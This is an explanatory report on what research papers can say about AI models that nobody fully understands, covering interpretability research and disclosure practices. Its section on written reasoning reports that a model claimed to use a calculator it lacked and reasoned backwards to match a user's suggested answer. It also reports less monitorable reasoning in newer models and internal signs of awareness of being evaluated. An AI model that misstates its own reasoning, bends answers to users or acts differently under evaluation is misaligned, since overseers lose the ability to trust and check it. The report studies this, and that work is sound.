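# Unexplained Parts of AI Systems and How Research Reports Can Describe the Rest

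## How AI systems enter research and what can be known about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that carry out tasks such as recognising objects in images, predicting outcomes or producing text. Developers build most current systems from many examples instead of writing the rules of the task by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. Those numbers and the plan for computing with them make up a *model*.

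Researchers in many fields use models as instruments. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) lists screening for anthrax spores, measuring differences between butterflies from photographs, improving breast cancer diagnosis and monitoring earthquakes in cities. Behavioural scientists use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text themselves. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues) describes researchers using these models to label texts, simulate how people would respond to an experiment, and talk with participants to try to teach or persuade them.

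Researchers who rely on an AI model have to describe it in their papers, though they often cannot fully explain it and another organisation may have built it. How much they can say depends on how the model was made and who holds which parts of it.

### How a model comes to be

Every model has an *architecture*, the fixed plan of what kinds of computing units it has, how many, and how they connect. A very small one fits on a line. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk like this:

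score = w₁ × age + w₂ × earlier hospital stays + b

The form of the equation is the architecture. w₁, w₂ and b are the *weights*, the numbers inside a model that are set during training and determine its outputs. Many papers call them parameters. Age and earlier stays are *features*, pieces of information the model uses as input. In a model that works on text, a word can be a feature.

Most large models are neural networks, which chain together many sums of this kind. Their units are arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on.

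Developers then collect the data. For the largest models, they gather text, images and sound from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. For a hospital model, the data may be a few columns from the patient records.

*Optimisation* is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, with its settings. In its usual form it starts from arbitrary weights, computes outputs for a small batch of examples, measures the error L against the known answers, and shifts every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the error:

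new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a step size that the developer picks. The procedure then repeats with the next batch, for thousands or millions of rounds. No person chooses the final weights. Søgaard notes that training is often extremely sensitive to the order of the batches, so two teams with the same architecture and the same data can end up with different models.

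Optimisation also produces patterns inside the network that nobody specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field guided by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Such a pattern is an *internal feature*, as distinct from the features the network receives as input.

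Developers train large language models in stages. Pre-training on a broad collection of data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data, or with feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others.

Developers test a model by comparing its outputs with known answers, ideally on examples not used in training. If information from the test examples reaches the model during training, a problem called *leakage*, the model looks more accurate than it is. A model that gives probabilities also needs good *calibration*, which means its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% risk should turn out positive. *External validation* is a more demanding test that uses data from people, places or times not used to build the model. A model that does well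 on held-back patients from the hospital where it was developed can still do badly at another hospital nearby.

People usually use a model as part of a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its standing instructions, filters, decision thresholds, search tools and updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that the same model may behave differently through a website and through a programming interface, because the standing instructions and safety layers differ. A paper that names only the model therefore does not identify what produced its results.

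Researchers' access to models also varies. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet without ever holding the weights. Because the provider can change the model, some providers offer *snapshots*, which are exact, dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, though its training data are usually still secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

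### Two invented cases

Two invented studies show how differently authors can stand towards the model they use.

In Case A, which is invented, a hospital research team builds its own model to predict whether a discharged patient will be readmitted. The model uses 20 patient variables, and the team trains it on 40,000 admissions.

In Case B, which is invented, a group of social scientists has 5,000 interview answers to sort into categories. They send each answer, with a written instruction called the *prompt*, to a hosted language model, which returns a label.

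| Detail | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and optimisation | In the authors' own code | Only what the provider publishes |
| Weights | The authors hold them | They stay on the provider's computers |
| Training data | Hospital records, which privacy rules may keep from readers | Usually secret |
| Exact version | The authors can archive a copy | A snapshot name, if one exists and the authors note it |
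| Accuracy on the task | The authors can measure it on admissions they kept out of training | The authors can measure it against labels from human coders |
| Reasons for a single output | Depends on the kind and size of the model | Nobody can give them in full |

The researchers in case B know almost nothing about how their instrument was made, but they can measure how well it labels their own interviews (the accuracy row). This requires people to label a sample by hand but no help from the provider. If the interviews, or similar ones with their labels, were already public, they may have been in the training data, and this leakage would inflate the measured accuracy.

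### Explaining a model and disclosing it

Explaining a model means saying why it gives an output, while disclosing it means stating what it is, what its developers trained it on and how well it works.

Søgaard distinguishes two questions that an explanation can answer. One is why a given input leads to a given output, and the other is how the training data led to these particular weights. Søgaard compares them to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a suspicious patch on the X-ray or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. A network is opaque with respect to either question when experts who inspect it cannot, in general, answer that question.

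Explanation and disclosure can each exist without the other. A decision tree, for example, is a flowchart of simple questions. Søgaard describes one that sorts coloured shapes. If the object is red, cylinders get a 1 and boxes a 0, and if it is blue, the numbers are swapped. Anyone can follow this from input to output. Researchers could publish in full a tree of the same size that predicts hospital readmission, without reporting whose records it came from or how often it is wrong. Readers could then explain every prediction but would have no grounds for relying on any of them.

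The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 language models, the largest with 32 billion weights, along with the training data, the code and the intermediate versions from every stage of development (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Even so, nobody can tell by reading the 32 billion weights why the model produced a particular sentence, and Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to prevent an expert from doing so. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* describes "glass box" systems, whose algorithm, data and model are all open to view. Researchers still call parts of these systems a black box because they do not fully understand how the algorithms operate.

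Researchers disagree about how fully large neural networks can be explained. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding such networks to work with nearer-term uses in safety.

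Official documents differ on whether transparency includes explaining how a model works. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, separates transparency from explainability and interpretability. Transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why". The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US drug and device regulator wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, instead counts a model's "logic" as one part of transparency, alongside its intended use, development and performance. The regulators ask for the logic "when available" but attach no such condition to the other three. That seems right, because being unable to explain a model does not excuse an author from reporting its training data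 or error rate.

### Unexplained, withheld, unreported

A detail about a model can be missing from a report for three reasons. It is *unexplained* if nobody knows it, *withheld* if the developer keeps it secret, and *unreported* if the author left it out.

The language model in case B put answer 3,112 under "distrust" and not under "fear", and this choice is unexplained. The authors can ask the model for its reasons, but the reasons it gives are further output and may not describe the computation that produced the label.

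One detail that developers withhold is how much a commercial model's training data overlaps with the tests on which they report its scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately discloses this overlap. Training data and computing power were among the topics on which the companies were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that drop may come from the index's new indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which shows that much of the nondisclosure is a choice. Companies also don't always keep disclosing the same information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

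Some details are unknown to readers for the more ordinary reason that researchers did not report them. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, many published studies refer only to "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4", names that cover several versions and configurations, and researchers often fail to record their prompts or leave them out of the paper. Researchers could report at least the prompts, since they wrote them.

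An older scheme, in *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), instead distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning algorithms. Secrecy corresponds to withheld details, and the third source to unexplained ones. Technical illiteracy concerns readers who cannot follow a description even when they have it, which is a matter of plain writing. Burrell studied systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Scientific papers differ because a researcher stands between the model and the public, and that researcher can forget things.

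It helps to distinguish details that are unreported, withheld or unexplained, because each calls for a different remedy. Only the author can supply an unreported detail, usually with little effort. A *reporting checklist*, an agreed list of items that a paper of a given kind should state, is meant to catch such omissions. If the provider withholds a detail, the author can say so or switch to a more open model. Partial methods exist for what remains unexplained. One produces *attribution scores*, numbers that indicate how much one feature contributed to an output, according to a stated method. The author can report the results of such methods along with their limits. Calling a model "a black box" obscures these differences, since the phrase can refer to a secret training set or an unreadable network.

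Some cases are borderline. Outsiders cannot tell whether a provider is hiding its overlap figure or never computed one, so an honest author writes only that the provider does not publish it. An unreported detail can also become impossible to recover. If the researchers in case B do not note the snapshot, and the provider changes or withdraws the model without notice, as Feuerriegel and colleagues warn can happen, this easily recorded detail may be permanently lost.

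### Who reads the disclosure

The people who read a disclosure in a scientific paper have quite different roles, and NIST recommends tailoring information to each person's role and knowledge.

Reviewers have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. In case A, they would ask how the team separated test admissions from training admissions, and whether any of the 20 variables reveals the outcome, such as a field staff fill in only when a patient returns. In case B, they would first look for the comparison with human coders.

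People who want to replicate a study need more detail than other readers: the code, the weights or snapshot name, the full prompts, and every setting. Even with all of this, they may not get the same outputs. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that a language model's answers can vary between runs even with its randomness setting at zero, because of the hardware. Replicators therefore also want to know how many times the authors ran the model and how much the labels changed between runs.

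Practitioners, such as a ward doctor or hospital manager considering adopting the readmission model, care less about how to rebuild it. The FDA principles list the information that helps them: the intended users and patients, how the output should affect a clinician's judgement, patient groups poorly represented in the training data, known failures, and notice of updates. For case A, this information includes the threshold above which the system flags a patient, because the threshold determines how many false alarms the ward will have to handle.

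Patients and research participants are easy to overlook because they seldom read the paper and may not know that a model was involved. The interviewees in case B have an interest in knowing that their words were sent to a company's computers and whether their consent covered this. A patient in case A may want to know whether a prediction influenced the discharge date, and how often such predictions are wrong for people of the same age and condition. Disclosure can answer both questions. The patient may also want an explanation of why the model made that prediction about them. The FDA principles encourage giving the basis of an output where that information is available and easily understood, but for a large network the doctor may have to reply that nobody knows, and then say how reliable such predictions have been.

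## What remains unexplained inside a trained model

Some models have weights that a reader can interpret one at a time. Suppose the team in case A had used logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with only two features, and training had produced this equation (the numbers are invented):

log-odds of readmission = −3 + 0.02 × age + 0.4 × earlier hospital stays

The odds are the chance of readmission divided by the chance of no readmission, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The weight 0.4, which statisticians call a coefficient, means that if two patients are the same age and one has had one more earlier stay, the model gives that patient odds about 1.5 times as high, because e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. This holds for every such pair, and anyone can check it with a calculator. It describes the model and does not establish that earlier stays cause readmission. The coefficient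 would also change if the team added a third feature. Still, the team could print it with a sentence of explanation, and readers would know what it does.

### Why one weight in a network means nothing alone

Neural networks break this link between one number and one meaning, and a network with a single unit is enough to show how. The unit multiplies the input x by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A second weight then multiplies what the unit passes on. Compare two such networks:

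output = 2 × max(0, 3x)

output = 20 × max(0, 0.3x)

Both give 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, but the inner weight is 3 in one and 0.3 in the other. Its size therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the outer weight. If the outer weight were negative, raising the inner one would lower the output, and when x is negative, the inner weight has no effect.

In a large language model, a weight affects the output through dozens of layers, and its effect depends on the input and on billions of other weights. Researchers who download an open-weight model can read the exact value of any weight, but they can't explain what the weight does from that alone.

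The other question that Søgaard distinguishes, why training produced these weights, also has a clean answer in the simplest models. In ordinary linear regression a formula gives the weights directly from the data:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is the table of features and y the column of outcomes. A statistician can delete one patient, recompute, and see exactly how far that patient had moved each weight. For a network there is no such formula, only a history. With a fixed step size η, each final weight is

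final w = starting w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where g_t is the rate at which the error changed with that weight in round t. A developer who logged every round could read off every term. But each term depends on the values of all the other weights at that moment, so removing one example early in training changes everything that follows. The only sure way to find out what the example did is to train again without it, which for a large model is far too expensive to do example by example. Some methods trace outputs back to training examples approximately.

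### Tracing a circuit

Researchers have got further in explaining why a given input leads to a given output. Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 show how far. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the internal features behind an output and the links between them, which together make up a *circuit*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

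A language model of this kind reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. It has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the other layers process the information at each position using units called *neurons*.

The first step is to find internal features. Ameisen and colleagues do not look for them among the neurons, which often respond to a jumble of things. They train a second network to imitate the neuron layers, and in simplified form its training minimises

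‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for activity)

where y is the output of the original layer, ŷ is the imitation's version of it, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty keeps most of the imitation's units silent on any given text. A researcher can then collect the passages that activate a particular unit and often see what they have in common, such as a mention of Texas. The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of these internal features.

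Next the researchers link the features for one particular prompt. The strength of a link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second:

A = a × w

Some parts of the computation, including the attention patterns, stay fixed at the values they had on that prompt. This makes the total input to a feature the sum of the links that lead into it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand.

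The first two steps describe only the imitation. In the third, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the rest of the computation changes as the graph predicts. They have good reason to check, since many interpretability methods can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

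Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. Together, the "Texas" features and features for naming a capital favoured "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

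That is strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state contributed to the answer. The explanation is still partial, because the graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed the state. Both routes operated at the same time, and Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying and chose which prompts to investigate, so the figure does not mean that researchers can explain a quarter of what the model does in use. The published examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues write that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

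Part of what remains unexplained appears in the method as error terms. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest imitation of a small 18-layer model by running it in place of the original neuron layers. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the imitation got wrong at each layer, and these corrections are the error terms. The patched version then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the researchers built it to do so. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and they have no incoming links, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

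The method also leaves attention partly unexplained. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information moved between words but not why the model drew on those words rather than others. In one test, the model completed the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly by affecting the attention patterns, an effect their graph could not show.

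### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers need the imitation network, with its error terms, only if they can't interpret the original neurons. For several years, most researchers believed they couldn't. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons.

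Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a simple example in which two neurons, A and B, represent five concepts. If A is at 0.5 and B at 0, the concept is "dog". If A is at 1 and B at 0.5, it is "apple". Neither neuron represents anything by itself, and someone who watched only A would see it respond to both dogs and apples. "Dog" and "heart" together may come out as "apple", but the scheme works well enough if the two seldom occur together.

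During 2026 several groups produced evidence that neurons are more readable than this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". They picked a small set of neurons C, fixed all the others at their average activity, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. Their score for the set is

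faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the strength of the preference, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons alone preserve the behaviour. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave a nearly perfect score. Learned internal features did no better for the same number of parts. Much of the improvement on earlier work with neurons came from measuring each neuron's own activity instead of the layer's combined output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The group also repeated the Dallas test with ordinary neurons and found small sets that encoded the step from city to state.

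Cammarata argues more broadly that the well-known examples of superposition were misreadings. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In this account, many apparent jumbles arose because a neuron's job expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

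The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The simulation covered only strong activity, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

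Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic research programme, suggest that earlier researchers saw more confusion because they mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". The two subjects look unrelated if one considers only what makes the neuron fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

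Two replies appeared on the forum LessWrong in November. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the 2.9% figure came from a single model and repeated the test on 23. With the same rise in error allowed, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose with model size, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many as the smallest. This number matters to anyone who has to explain one output, because it is how many neurons they must account for.

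The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), accepts much of the new work but points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. The average error over ordinary text is poor evidence about such behaviour, because it would hardly change if a model behaved very oddly on one input in a million.

The newer evidence favours readable neurons, at least where they fire strongly. This helps circuit tracing, which can then work on the original model instead of an imitation. But the connections may still be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly legible features have to communicate through a channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight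 between them that does nothing useful, and a reader of the weights would mistake it for part of the mechanism.

Case B gives an idea of what a legible neuron would explain about a decision. The social scientists cannot look inside their hosted model, but suppose they repeat the labelling with an open-weight one. They find a neuron that responds to broken promises, and it fires on answer 3,112, which the model labels "distrust" and not "fear". The model's preference for one label over the other is roughly a sum of many contributions:

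preference for "distrust" over "fear" = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

If the broken-promises neuron contributes 0.8 and the total is 0.1, everything else in the network adds up to −0.7, and the label was a close call. The researchers could truthfully report that this neuron favoured "distrust" and confirm it by switching the neuron off, but they could not present it as the reason for the label. They still would not know why the attention layers passed on those words, or why training gave the neuron this role.

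A readable neuron also may not be the best tool for a practical task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its aims

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. The company's interpretability team spent years trying to change that by breaking networks into parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey gave practical reasons for the team's turn to nearer-term work. The team wants results that help within about 6 to 18 months. Developers already have unwanted behaviour to explain, and an investigation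 often depends on finding out what was happening inside the model when it acted. Reading a model's outputs may also reveal less as models do more of their work without writing it down.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls pragmatic interpretability. Two of the best-placed teams no longer treat a full explanation as their main goal, and an author who uses a large model should not expect to be able to cite one soon. Neither change proves that a full explanation is impossible, and Cammarata's essay is an argument for optimism.

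Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity directly into sentences instead of listing its mechanisms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description of them. The second tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies more when the recovered numbers are closer to the originals.

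The descriptions are much easier to use than a graph with thousands of links. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, concedes that the output of the company's earlier tools needs interpretation. The new method's weakness is its training reward, which, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, does not explicitly encourage descriptions that are faithful or even interpretable. The numbers can be reconstructed well from a description even if some of its sentences are wrong. The team found that descriptions became more informative during training, and it checked important findings by independent methods. A researcher who includes such a description in a paper would also need to check it independently.

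### Written reasoning is not a record of the computation

Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these steps can affect the answer, because the model takes them as input when it produces later tokens. But most of the computation behind each token is not written out, so a report that presents the steps as the model's reasons leaves most of that computation unexplained.

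Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, and the steps it wrote matched the graph of its internal computation, which showed it calculating the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of any calculation in the graph, but they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

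In the third case, the problem was to multiply that same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph contained a path that ran backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and the model then wrote down 0.8 as if it were the cosine. A reader with only the text would have seen an ordinary derivation. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, wrong suggestions did not change the final answer.

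Three somewhat artificial prompts cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that fluent steps can misdescribe the computation. More recent measurements suggest that the written text is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less *monitorable* (less useful to someone reading it to catch problems) than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to being evaluated although its text did not.

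The researchers in case B could still use the model's written reasoning. Suppose the model writes that it chose "distrust" because the speaker mentions a broken promise. The researchers can delete that phrase from the answer and run the model again, several times because outputs vary. If the label changes, the phrase mattered, although the test doesn't show how; if the label stays the same, the model did not need the phrase to reach it. The test doesn't require access to the weights, so the researchers could run it on a sample of a few hundred answers and report how often the stated reason made a difference.

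### A theorem about simple explanations

All these explanations are simpler than the model they describe. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that such simplicity has a cost. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. Rao's *complexity gap theorem* is then:

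if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is an input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x)

The constant c depends only on the programming language. An explanation substantially simpler than the model must give a different output than the model does for at least one input.

If g is simpler than f, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. The shortest program for f could then be no longer than that one, which contradicts the assumption that f is more complex.

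The result is sound, but it nearly restates the definition of K and is easy to overinterpret. A model with billions of weights is not necessarily complex in this sense. If all the weights in its last layer were zero, it would give the same output for every input, and a one-line program would match it perfectly. No general procedure can calculate K, so researchers usually cannot prove how complex their model is.

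More importantly, the theorem guarantees one disagreement but does not specify where it is. Suppose the readmission model in case A agrees with a ten-line rule for every patient up to the age of 120 and produces erratic numbers above that age. A program for the whole model might have to be very long to reproduce the erratic part. Any short explanation would then be wrong somewhere, but it could be wrong only for ages above 120, where there are no patients.

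Rao also states a stronger lemma, that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero even if only some inputs ever occur. The imagined model is a counterexample, because the ten-line rule has zero error when averaged over real patients. Rao's proof assumes that one could add corrections for the inputs that never occur and still have a program shorter than the shortest possible one, but the corrections may take up most of the length.

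The disagreements could equally fall on the patients who matter most, such as those with a rare combination of diseases. Only a test can show whether they do. The team in case A could run the model and the ten-line rule on 8,000 admissions kept out of training. If the two differ on 240, the rule matches the model 97% of the time, and the team can look at who the 240 patients are. If the team offers the rule as an explanation, both the percentage and a description of those patients belong in the paper.

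Rao argues that some proposals for regulating AI demand the mathematically impossible. This argument applies to a rule requiring every model to have a simple explanation that is right for every input, but not to a rule under which developers give a simple explanation and state how often it is wrong. Another of Rao's results also suggests that less demanding rules are possible, because an explanation of a model's behaviour in one region of inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of all its behaviour.

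### Race in medical images

A model can be very accurate even when nobody can say roughly what it relies on. For example, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists cannot do this, and there was no known sign in the images for them to look for.

The main experiments used three collections of chest X-rays from more than 240,000 patients. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which for Black patients is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient of another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On patients held back from training, the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99. For models trained on one collection and tested on another, it was still between 0.96 and 0.98. Models for other kinds of image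 reached 0.91 on hand X-rays and 0.84 on mammograms.

The team then tested cues that might explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55. Breast density combined with age reached 0.61, and the diseases recorded for each patient reached at most 0.61. When the researchers removed information about bone density from the X-rays, the AUC was still 0.94 or above. They also could not trace the signal to one part of the body, or to coarse shapes or fine texture alone.

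These tests rule out each candidate as the main explanation, but they do not rule out a combination of many weak cues or a cue that no one thought to test. In 2021 the researchers could report the models' accuracy with great confidence but could say very little about the reason for it.

Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal weights fixed, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so the network contained information about race. This does not show that the network used that information to detect disease, but it does mean that a hospital cannot assume a model ignores race just because nobody gave it race as a feature. Banerjee and colleagues worry that a model could use race to misclassify Black patients and that radiologists, who see only the images, would not notice.

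Authors can look for that harm without solving the puzzle. If the test data include each patient's recorded race, they can report how often the model misses disease in each group. Readers would then know of a problem if the rates differed, even though its cause remained unknown. Equal rates would not prove that the model ignores race.

The table sorts the questions a reader might put to an author by how much of an answer is possible today.

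| Question about a trained model | Can an author state the answer? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| What does a coefficient in a small regression mean? | Yes | It holds with the other features fixed |
| How often is the model right on the test cases? | Yes | The author needs the correct answers |
| How often does a simpler rule match the model? | Yes | The figure covers only the kinds of input tested |
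| Which concepts are active inside a network? | In part | This needs internal access and works best for strong activity |
| What steps led to one output? | In part | Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried |
| Does the written reasoning match the computation? | In part | Researchers have checked individual cases |
| What is the complete reason for one output of a large network? | No | Error terms and attention patterns remain unexplained |
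| What does one weight in a large network mean by itself? | No | Its effect depends on the other weights and the input |
| Why did training produce exactly these weights? | No | Tracing to training examples gives approximate answers |

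## How influential features are found and what the scores leave out

Researchers can find out which inputs a model relies on by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output, without reading the model's weights. This works as well for a model made of hundreds of decision trees as for a neural network. The result is usually a list of attribution scores, one for each feature. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls an explanation *local* if it concerns a single prediction and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour across all its predictions.

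Suppose the team in case A chose *gradient-boosted trees*, a model that adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. A person can read any one of the trees but can't follow all of them at once. The team wants to report which of the 20 patient variables the model depends on most.

### Shuffling one feature

*Permutation importance* is a global score that is easy to compute. The team measures the model's accuracy on the 8,000 admissions it kept out of training. It then shuffles one column, such as the number of earlier hospital stays, so that each patient gets some other patient's value, and measures the accuracy of the same model again:

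importance of feature j = accuracy on the real data − accuracy with column j shuffled

If the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.70 (invented numbers), the importance of earlier stays is 0.06. A single shuffle can give an unusual result by chance, so the team repeats it, perhaps 50 times, and averages the results. None of this requires retraining the model.

This is a good way to catch a mistake. If one of the 20 variables revealed the outcome, shuffling it would sharply reduce the model's accuracy and put it at the top of the list, where a ward nurse would see that it did not belong. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations produced after the fact are often unfaithful to the model and that researchers should concentrate on verifying outputs, but they also accept that these tools help with debugging.

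Permutation importance does not show whether having more earlier stays raises or lowers the predicted risk. Shuffling also produces impossible patients, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year history of heart failure, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, note that correlated features can also look less important than they are. When the team shuffles one of them, the other still contains much of the same information.

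### Sharing out one patient's risk

A doctor may want to know why the model gave a particular patient a high risk. The most popular method uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. Each feature's share is called its *Shapley value*, and most researchers compute these values with a software package called SHAP.

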